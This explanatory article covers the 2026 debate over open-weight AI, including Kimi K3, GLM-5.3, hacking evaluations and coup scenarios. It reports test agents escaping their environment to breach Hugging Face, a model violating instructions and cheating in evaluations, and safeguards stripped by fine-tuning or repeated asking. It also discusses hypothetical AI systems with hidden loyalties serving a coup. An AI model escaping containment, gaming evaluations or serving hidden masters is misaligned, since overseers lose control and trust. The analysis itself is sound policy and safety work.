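# Open-weight AI and the safety community: weighing proliferation risk against concentration of power

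## Open weights, the two risks and the two camps

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Most of the best-known AI systems, including OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, are closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, where the developer can monitor them and cut off their access. AI safety researchers disagree about whether companies should keep publishing the weights of their most capable models. Some fear what a great many unsupervised users could do with these models, while others fear leaving the only copies in the hands of a few companies or governments. The dispute is some years old, but it grew much more intense in July 2026, when a Chinese company announced an open-weight model close to the best American ones and much of the US technology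 industry signed a letter defending open release.

### What a developer publishes

A language model turns text into numbers and runs them through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the stored values it multiplies by. Training adjusts them little by little until the output is good, and for leading models this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The result is a file. Kimi K3, the model at the centre of the July events, has 2.8 trillion weights, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted that the download was 1.56 terabytes (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). That fits on an ordinary external hard drive, but running the model takes far more memory than a home computer has.

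Bengio and colleagues rank the ways of sharing a model by how much access they give. At the first level, the public has no access. At the second, people can use the model through an app. At the third, they can use it through a programming interface that lets other software send it requests, and at the fourth, through a service that also lets customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). These four levels count as closed because the model stays on machines the developer controls. At the fifth level, the developer publishes the weights. Higher levels also include the training data and code, with or without limits on use.

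The term "open source" fits only the most open models, though journalists and companies often apply it to any model that can be downloaded. Kimi K3 does not qualify, because its licence requires any business that sells access to models and has revenue above 20 million dollars over twelve months to sign a separate agreement with the developer, Moonshot AI, before using K3 commercially. Such a licence constrains companies that care about being sued, but it does not stop someone who has the file and ignores the terms.

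### Why a release is permanent

A closed model has safeguards both in its weights and around them. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, and also filters inputs and outputs, monitors accounts and can ban customers. Publishing the weights removes the outer safeguards, because people who run the model on their own machines have no reason to install the developer's filters. The trained refusals last only until someone retrains the model, which takes far less money and skill than building it did. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a commentary from early 2026, counted thousands of variants on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, whose makers had deliberately removed every safeguard.

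A company can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes releases as "one-directional". Hugging Face can delete a file, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual users, but anyone who has saved a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere. The host of a closed model can also fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas the publisher of an open one can only offer a new version and hope that people adopt it.

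In June 2026 the US government, citing a security vulnerability, used export controls to force two of Anthropic's closed models off the market for nearly three weeks. That summer Moonshot published the weights of K3, and by Willison's account seven companies were already selling access to it that day through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. After that, no order to Moonshot could have taken the model out of circulation. People who worry about misuse see this as losing the ability to withdraw a dangerous model in an emergency. People who worry about governments and large companies may look at the June episode and ask who else might one day have that ability.

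Closed weights can still be stolen. A theft would resemble an open release without any of the preparation, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

Almost nobody in the dispute objects to open release as such. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which seeks a position between full openness and closure, points out that even the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ so much in capability that judging them as one class makes little sense. The dispute is about models at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time. The lag is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Bengio and colleagues estimated it at under a year in February 2026, based on prominent benchmarks, and the blogger Scott Alexander estimated it at about six months that August.

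### The two risks

Proliferation risk is the expected harm from dangerous AI capabilities reaching many actors whom nobody can monitor or stop. The most concerning capabilities are breaking into computer systems and helping someone make a biological weapon. Open release directly affects this risk because developers cannot monitor how people use the models they download.

Power concentration means a few people, firms or states using AI to gain control over others, with nobody able to check that control. A company that alone had the most capable systems might gain such control, and so might a government that seized them. Supporters of open release expect published weights to counter this by leaving capable AI in many hands, but whether publishing weights has this effect is part of the dispute.

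People use "concentration of power" for problems of very different size. The signatories of the July letter warn against the gains of AI becoming "concentrated in a few hands", by which they mainly mean a market with too few suppliers, high prices and customers who cannot leave. Safety researchers usually mean something more serious, up to a group that elections, courts and rival states could no longer remove from power. Competition among suppliers might help with the first problem without reducing the second.

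The debate also covers loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct, up to a takeover. It is not obvious which side's case this risk strengthens. Tse and colleagues left it off their list of the risks that open release makes worse because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release increases it.

### July 2026

Moonshot AI, a company based in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. In blind comparisons run by the evaluation company Arena, developers preferred it to every leading American model for building the visible part of websites, and it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's general text ranking, as Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Those rankings measure which answers people prefer, not how much a model would help an attacker. Moonshot had promised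 to release the weights on 27 July, so for the first eleven days K3 was in practice a closed model that nobody outside the company could inspect or alter.

Before the weights were released, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models because it feared a serious cyberattack and wanted to keep the American lead. On 22 July, Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that both leading closed-model companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight systems.

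Two days later, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* asked US policymakers to support open models and avoid "premature restrictions" on them. The letter's signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers cannot control weights once they are published and altered versions are hard to trace. They answered that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can examine, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output, which American officials had accused Chinese companies of using to copy American systems. The letter did not mention China or Moonshot.

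Press reports differ on who organised the letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes it as "led by Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang". Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, named both companies as leaders, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, wrote that Microsoft had "shepherded" it. The letter names no organiser and lists its signatories alphabetically. Huang did most to publicise it, in his first post on the social network X. The administrative work points to Microsoft, which kept the full list of signatories on its website, took enquiries and later announced there that it was "no longer adding new signatories". The safest description is a joint industry letter that Microsoft administered.

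Nvidia's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), posted on 24 July, has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Willison counted 235 signatories on 2 August, and Microsoft's copy (2026) gives "more than 270" as of 3 August. OpenAI's signature looks odd given its warnings a few days earlier, though the company had told Axios that it favoured open models within a national framework, without saying how the framework would work.

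Anthropic did not sign the letter. On 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights as promised, Anthropic posted a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with much of the letter, but rejected its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers. He asked instead for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and tighter controls on chips and large-scale distillation.

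A second open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July. In it, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. According to Willison, 1,324 people signed it. They included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, which had signed the open-weights letter days before. Support for open release and alarm about the speed of AI progress can evidently exist in the same company.

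Companies on both sides of this debate have commercial interests in it. Nvidia sells chips for running both open and closed models. Replit, an early signatory, builds its product on other companies' models and benefits when they are cheap. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, accused it of presenting its business interests as safety concerns. Forlini (2026) concluded in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that everyone speaking against a ban had a business reason to do so. The letter is therefore good evidence of what the industry wants, but not of what safety researchers think.

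### The safety community and its range of views

The safety community is a loose network. Scott Alexander, a member, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) as a band of AI safety advocates, effective altruists, rationalists and pause activists who worry that superintelligent AI could end or permanently cripple humanity. Effective altruists try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Rationalists are a community that grew up around online writing about clear thinking, and pause activists want to halt the development of more powerful AI. The safety community also includes researchers at companies, universities, government institutes and non-profits who study dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour in AI models. Some of them work for Anthropic, so the community overlaps with the industry, and in Anthropic's case it is hard to tell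 a safety view from a commercial one.

Permissive researchers tolerate open releases near the frontier, restrictive ones want limits on them, and most people are somewhere in between. Amodei is towards the restrictive end but opposes a ban. Alexander is nearer the permissive end. He doubts that open weights can last, and would rather wait for events than spend political effort on prohibition. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, published a framework that lists the diffusion of power among the benefits of openness. It also has developers treat dangerous capabilities as a warning sign earlier in an open model than in a closed one, because no service stands between the open model and its users.

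Many supporters of open weights suspected that the safety community was behind the push for restrictions. Alexander thought this suspicion reasonable but mistaken. He wrote that most AI safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral", and he knew of none that made opposition to open weights central to its campaigning. A few had proposed policies that would rule out open models, but they regarded this effect as collateral damage. This is one well-connected observer's impression, and Alexander admitted that he did not follow every organisation and asked readers for counter-examples. The list of signatories also fits this impression, since it does not include METR or Apollo Research, two well-known non-profits that test models for dangerous behaviour. Organisations may stay quiet because they are undecided, want to keep allies or think other causes matter more, so it would be wrong to count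 them in either camp.

People who do take a position on a release like Kimi K3 can disagree for two reasons. They may expect the same consequences, such as a higher chance of an engineered epidemic and a lower chance of a few firms gaining unchecked power, but weigh them differently. Or they may weigh the consequences the same way but expect different ones, because one person thinks attackers will gain most from the model and another thinks defenders will. Better evidence could narrow the second kind of disagreement but would do little for the first, which is about values. Which kind divides the two camps?

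## What proliferation risk covers and how large it is thought to be

People disagree about what an open release will do partly because they picture different attackers. A military intelligence agency, a small-time extortionist and an unsupervised AI agent would each gain something different from a downloadable model, so a claim that is true of one can be badly wrong about another.

### Who might do the harm

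Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and the best criminal groups, have skilled staff, money and patience. Many of them could get an equivalent model without any open release, by training one, stealing one or using a closed service through false accounts. Opportunists have few of these resources, and can do serious damage only if they can get a capable tool cheaply and use it unmonitored. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) breaks the difference down into six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Zhang complains that developers who test models for misuse often do not state which kind of attacker they have in mind.

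An AI system can also cause harm on its own. An agent running on open weights may ignore its instructions, and no developer can notice or shut it down. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model Z.ai launched in August 2026, violated instructions during its evaluations. Closed models misbehave too, but OpenAI could switch off its own test agents when they escaped their environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, an incident described in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

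Tse and colleagues found no good evidence that open release worsens loss of control, but they do list a more mundane kind of accident. Fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data can weaken its safety training, so a business that adapts an open model for its own use may make it less safe without knowing it.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. For one attacker, it is the chance of success with the new model minus the chance without it, multiplied by the damage a success would do. The marginal risk of the whole release is the sum of these amounts over everyone who might use the model.

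How much an open release adds to the risk depends on the actor, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 state agencies each have a 60 per cent chance a year of breaking into some kind of target, and a new open model raises this to 61 per cent. The release then adds 0.2 break-ins a year. If 10,000 opportunists each have a 0.1 per cent chance and the same model raises it to 1 per cent, that adds 90 break-ins. A state break-in would have to do 450 times as much damage as an opportunist's for the two increases to cause equal harm. The claim that attackers already have such tools is therefore right about the agencies but may be quite wrong about the opportunists.

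It is unclear whether opportunists can use the very largest models. Tse and colleagues think the risk from frontier models lies mainly with well-resourced actors, because running and retraining these models takes a great deal of computing power and skill. But one skilled person can remove a model's safeguards and share the altered copy with everyone else. Opportunists also do not need to own the hardware, since several companies were renting out Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot published it. A commercial host can refuse a customer, but the customer can then try another.

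Small increases in risk can also add up over successive releases. Suppose each of five new models raises the opportunists' chance by 0.2 percentage points. Each adds 20 break-ins a year, and each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what people could already download. After the fifth release, the expected number of break-ins by opportunists has risen from 10 a year to 110. A general policy on releases therefore has to count their combined effect, even though marginal risk is a sound way to judge a single release.

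The measure also needs a baseline, an agreed estimate of what attackers could do without the model, which Zhang notes is often hard to establish. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it published in August 2025, show why. Before release, OpenAI simulated an attacker by retraining the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. On questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model of the time, by Zhang's account. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the leading models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add some new biological capability, and went ahead. The addition was small compared with what other open models already offered that summer, but it would have been much larger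 if no such model had been available to download. The scores alone cannot show which baseline is right.

### How far open models trail

The lag determines how long defenders have before anyone can download a capability that has appeared in closed models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking ability of models since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025.

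AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption, ranging from beginner level to problems that require ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far, on average, as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model not quite seven months older. AISI has less confidence in this second result because it rests on fewer tests and because a model may stall as easily from poor long-range planning as from poor hacking.

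Other estimates fall in the same range. Lyptus Research used 291 cyber tasks and found that open models lag closed ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as a closed model four months older and about as good overall as one six months older. Lyptus also found that the length of the cyber tasks models can handle has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. Together, the two Lyptus figures imply that the best open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones can, and that the gap in task length will keep growing if the lag stays the same in months.

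All these comparisons used closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI said its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the British and American institutes, which asked Kimi K3 to attack 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, a multi-step attack test, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once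 in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards for these tests, so the results compare the models' abilities, not what an ordinary customer could get from each.

### GLM-5.3

The next Chinese model came much closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes how Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, then held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tried the model. Z.ai's own scores, which Baptista and Chen reported that August, put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding and confirming known flaws (84.5 per cent to 83.8) but well behind at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4 per cent to 78.0). Still, the institutes had scored K3 at 32 per cent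 on the same test of attacks only weeks before, though Z.ai ran its own trial and may have set it up differently.

On 29 September, Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview had done in April. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports 50 working attacks in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On that measure, an open model had repeated the April jump in under five months, as one would expect from AISI's lag.

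Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits commercially from a finding that a rival's free product is dangerous. But the American government had reached a similar view on capability twelve days earlier, when CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Of Anthropic's claims, those about safeguards depend most on its own testing. Using only simple methods, Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, depending on the technique. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit as well.

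### Why safeguards in open models come off

A model learns to refuse requests through training, so anyone who has its weights can train it to stop refusing. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) accept that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards. The realistic aim is to make this so laborious that most people give up. Casper's co-authors include staff of both Hugging Face and AISI, so this is not a partisan view.

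Getting past a model's safeguards often takes no retraining. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but it complied when testers asked a few more times. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting attacks.

One response is to filter the training data so that the model never reads, for example, the technical literature on dangerous pathogens. Casper and colleagues describe several experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks. In one, it used less than 1 per cent of the computing power that training took, though it also removed many harmless documents. But when OpenAI's researchers tried a version of filtering on gpt-oss, it did not work. Filtering seems to work best for removing a whole scientific field, and poorly for changing a habit, such as willingness to answer harmful requests. It is also unclear whether it can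 work for hacking, because attackers and defenders use largely the same knowledge.

Other researchers are trying training methods that make a model resist later tampering or "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. AE Studio, a software company with an AI safety research group, and Anthropic have worked on modular training, which aims to gather hazardous knowledge in a part of the network that a developer could leave out of the published model. If such methods succeed, an open model's refusals will matter less, because the model will have less hazardous knowledge to withhold. No developer of a near-frontier open model has yet shown that these methods work.

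### Attack and defence in software

The offence-defence balance describes whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more when everyone has it. In cybersecurity, the optimistic view is that defenders can use the same model to find vulnerabilities before attackers do. They can also adapt an open model and run it on their own machines, which keeps confidential data in-house.

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has become the favourite example of open models helping defenders. Closed models failed to help the company respond, so it turned to GLM-5.2. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, recounts the breach and also describes how the writer's own team tripped the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by requesting a security scan of its software. An earlier letter, *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, calls the breach a clear example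 of open models making defence easier. The breach does show closed models' safeguards failing to tell a defender from an attacker, but one incident is weak evidence about whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

The pessimistic answer begins with the attacker's easier task. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to guard them all. Defenders also cannot yet trust AI tools enough to install them in the critical systems that attackers most want to reach, whereas an attacker loses little when a tool fails. In an early poll that Zhang cites, experts leaned towards the view that offence has the advantage, at least in the short term.

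AI helps defenders under either answer. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, through Project Glasswing, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything comparable. The narrower dispute is over whether defenders need published weights or only reliable access to a strong model. A large bank or a browser maker may well get on a list of trusted users. A small hospital or a volunteer software project may not, and an open model could be the only strong one that will do this work for them. But these organisations are also the slowest to repair the flaws it finds.

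Some security specialists think the argument is over. Uren (2026) took that view in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in June, the same week that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance urged organisations to prepare for faster and more skilful attacks. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, is alarmed by open models and expects attackers to use them to find secret flaws and run long frauds with little human effort, but wants to move the discussion away from denying attackers access. This position makes sense if open models will stay a few months behind closed ones whatever governments do. It gives no reason to shorten that lag, because AISI counts those months as time for defenders with access to closed models to prepare.

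### Attack and defence in biology

Defence against disease is much slower than defence against cyberattacks. A software company can release a fix within days of learning about a flaw, while a new vaccine takes months at best and then has to reach people. Defenders in biology also gain less from dangerous capabilities, since a model can help a hospital or a vaccine team a good deal without being able to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Open release therefore looks harder to justify in biology than in cybersecurity, even to someone who believes openness favours the defender in software.

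Others argue that information is only a small part of what an attacker lacks, since making a biological weapon also takes materials, equipment and hands-on skill, which cannot be downloaded. Tests have begun to weaken this argument. AISI finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Advice on why an experiment failed is close to the practical know-how that attackers were thought to lack, although good advice does not guarantee that a novice will succeed in the lab.

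AI companies have been unable to rule out this danger. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would assist moderately resourced state weapons programmes. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, even as published, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

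AISI warns against applying its lag estimate for hacking to other fields, and the gpt-oss result suggests that on some biological tests the gap had nearly closed by August 2025. But dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from useful knowledge in biology, so if data filtering works in any field, it should work there. A developer could then publish a model that is strong at programming and weak at virology.

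### From test scores to harm

Researchers have measured how models perform on tests, how often their safeguards fail and how many months separate one release from another, but estimates of the resulting harm are extrapolations. The Last Ones has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route to the goal that its designers built in, so K3's single success is evidence about small, weakly protected networks that someone has already entered. The tests may also understate what open models can do, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger as saying that such tests "cannot show that [a model] is safe."

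Evidence from real attacks is thinner. Saxe cites cases documented by Google and the security company CrowdStrike in which attackers used AI to write malicious software, and Bengio and colleagues mention similar findings by AI companies. These cases show that AI helps attackers, but not how much open weights add. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, pointed out in a reply to Anthropic on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. Lambert argued that this weakens the case for a ban.

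The observation is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence against a slower rise in attacks, because investigations take time and the developer of an open model can't see how it is used. A closed company that found no abuse in its logs would have better evidence.

There is even less evidence to check in biology. If an engineered epidemic could kill millions but is improbable in any one year, a decade without one would tell us little about whether the yearly chance is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. An estimate of expected deaths from open release, such as the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's, therefore has to rest on judgements about how many people would try to cause an epidemic, how much a model would help them and what would stop them.

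## What power concentration covers and how likely it is thought to be

Estimates of the likelihood of power concentration are based on even less observation than estimates for engineered epidemics. Nobody has yet used AI to take over a country, and there is no test of the danger comparable to AISI's simulated attacks. "Power concentration" is also a loose term, which causes trouble because a policy that guards against one kind can make another more likely.

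### Four fears under one name

The most familiar meaning of power concentration is a market with few sellers. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated that three providers account for about 88 per cent of American enterprises' use of language models through programming interfaces. Hrant Kostanyan cites the figure in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), arguing that so few suppliers can dictate prices and terms, and that one outage or policy change would affect every business built on their models. Kostanyan works for Reflection, an AI company that signed the July letter, which mostly referred to this kind of concentration. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* calls AI "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech" and raises concerns about public institutions as well as markets. In both versions, a government still has authority over the companies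 and can tax them, fine them or break them up.

A second fear is that a small group will use AI to seize control of the government. This has never happened, so researchers use invented scenarios. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, describes one in which the US government merges all frontier AI development into a single project in 2030 and puts a Dr Nathan Reeves in charge. Reeves replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system. The army buys drones and tanks that run on these systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

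The takeover need not look like a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar described an America where elections continue and voters are content because they are getting richer, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reportedly described an outcome between market dominance and a coup. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), one of his three possible endings has a single company strong enough to shut out every rival and "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. That would go beyond any monopoly antitrust cases have dealt with, because the company could destroy its competitors' machines.

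Other people use "power concentration" to mean that an autocracy might overtake the democracies. The ruler already holds power and doesn't need to seize it, so the danger is that the ruler's country gets the best AI first. China is the usual example. Autocracies already use AI for repression, and the Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) describes it as giving authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency. An open-weights supporter who wants American models to beat Chinese ones and a researcher who dreads an American president with an automated army can both say they are worried about concentrated power, yet want nearly opposite things.

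The last meaning concerns the restrictions themselves, which give whoever sets them a new power over which models the public may use. The US government used such a power in June 2026, when it forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. That was far from tyranny, but a government with worse motives would have the same power. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar writes that more government oversight of AI companies could make a company takeover harder and a takeover by officials easier. Companies can also gain by lobbying for rules that hold back their competitors.

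Forethought describes a less obvious way for safety rules to concentrate power. In its scenario, a developer withholds its most dangerous capabilities from the public, and then from most of its own staff. The chief executive asks for an exemption, citing productivity, and the head of state asks for one, citing national security. Each step is easy to defend, but together they leave unrestricted access to the few people best placed to abuse it.

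80,000 Hours acknowledges that such restrictions also have a benefit, because terrorists would not have dangerous capabilities if only one actor did. Hadshar replies that regulation and international agreements could reduce misuse without a monopoly, and that competing for one could make governments and companies more reckless.

Acting on one of these fears can bring about the others. In another invented story from the same profile, American officials worry that China is about to overtake them, so they merge American AI companies under a council of officials and executives. The leading company, Apex, gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president tries to block a merger that would give one firm 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI, the council's economic models forecast that China will pull ahead, and he gives up. By 2035 Apex and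 its merger partner are steering every major decision. A policy meant to stop an autocracy from winning has produced a monopoly, a powerful gatekeeper and something close to a silent coup.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* covers only the far end of this range. Its definition requires that AI let one actor or a small group severely disempower a majority of people, and that this become structurally entrenched. Three firms with 88 per cent of a market do not meet that definition. One of the best-known scenarios in the field, from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), does not meet it either, because humanity could permanently lose control without any small group gaining it. In that scenario, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because machines do the work that people used to be needed for. For example, a state that lives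 on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to keep offices running, and workers to turn up. In mature democracies, soldiers stay loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to do the same, so coups there almost never happen. In its report, Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove the need for human helpers. It assumes systems that are better than the top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and identifies three dangers they would bring.

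The first is an AI workforce loyal to a leader. An organisation that replaces its staff with AI has to decide whose instructions the AI will follow, and its leaders will push for their own. If the military buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and in the rush nobody specifies which takes priority, the robots will in some situations carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused. Writing a better rule is hard because commanders have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis the courts and the president may disagree about what the law is. The robots also can't refuse orders so readily that they are useless as soldiers, but if they never refuse, a leader could easily use them for a coup.

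The second is hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve its institution but secretly works for someone else. Researchers have already built simple models that conceal their aims. In April 2025 such deception was still crude and easy to discover, and inserting it into a major model would have taken a lot of technical work by many people, any of whom might have talked. If AI systems do the research, a chief executive can tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal without needing human accomplices, and that generation can pass the loyalty on to the one after it. By the time the army inspects a system it wants to buy, the tampering may be several generations old, and the inspectors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting.

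The third is exclusive access. The danger comes from only a few people having superhuman AI strategists and hackers, since rival groups could keep each other in check if everyone had them. Forethought expected rising costs, government mergers and faster progress at the leading company to reduce the number of frontier developers. It also expected access to narrow within each company, as AI took over researchers' work and only senior leaders still needed the best models. Those leaders might be able to hide how capable the models were, since Forethought found no requirement to disclose the abilities of models used only internally.

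Each of these makes the others easier. A president who alone has a superhuman adviser can ask it how to get obedient robots past the legislature, and a chief executive with the best hacking model can plant loyalties in AI systems that no auditor will find. A coup could happen through robots with a flawed chain of command, robots secretly loyal to someone, the hacking of an automated army, or a secret build-up of weapons. The plotters would not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that persuaded the rest not to intervene.

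Forethought's reasoning is careful, but it concerns machines that did not exist when the report was published, and the evidence since then is mixed. The number of developers near the frontier has not shrunk as the report expected. In April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led a well-known test of graduate-level science questions, but by the summer of 2026 two Chinese companies were only months behind them. Access to the most dangerous capabilities has narrowed, however. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations. Cotra (2026) also points out in *Could a company overpower nations?* that if AI starts to speed up AI research enormously, a lag of a few months becomes a much larger gap in ability. Police and armies might then have to rely on one company's AI for protection against that same company's AI.

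Forethought mostly recommends spreading access to AI and adding checks. It wants developers to train AI to follow the law, let outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and share their best capabilities with several independent bodies. It wants governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and avoid a single national project unless other risks make one necessary. Sharing capabilities with several trusted bodies is much more limited than publishing weights, and whether publishing them would help is a separate question.

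### The November 2026 estimates

The most detailed numerical estimate of these dangers is by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026. *Paths to extreme power concentration* gives a probability for each route by which a tiny group could take control, and estimates the overall chance that fewer than 25 people come to control the future at about 23 per cent.

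Heads of government play a part in most of the scenarios behind that figure. Two routes contribute the most. In one, an autocratic state pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, and in the other, the elected leader of a democracy teams up with a top AI company. Routes that need only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total. nonplus thinks this share is smaller because a company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. This is a problem for anyone who supports open weights mainly out of fear of the big AI companies, because the larger danger on these estimates is in government.

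Policies that reduce one risk of power concentration can increase another. The obvious way to stop an autocracy from overtaking the democracies is to put their AI development under one government and speed it up. But that brings a head of government and a leading company together, which is the other large route to concentrated power. An adviser who believed both estimates would have to consider how much each step towards winning the race adds to the risk at home.

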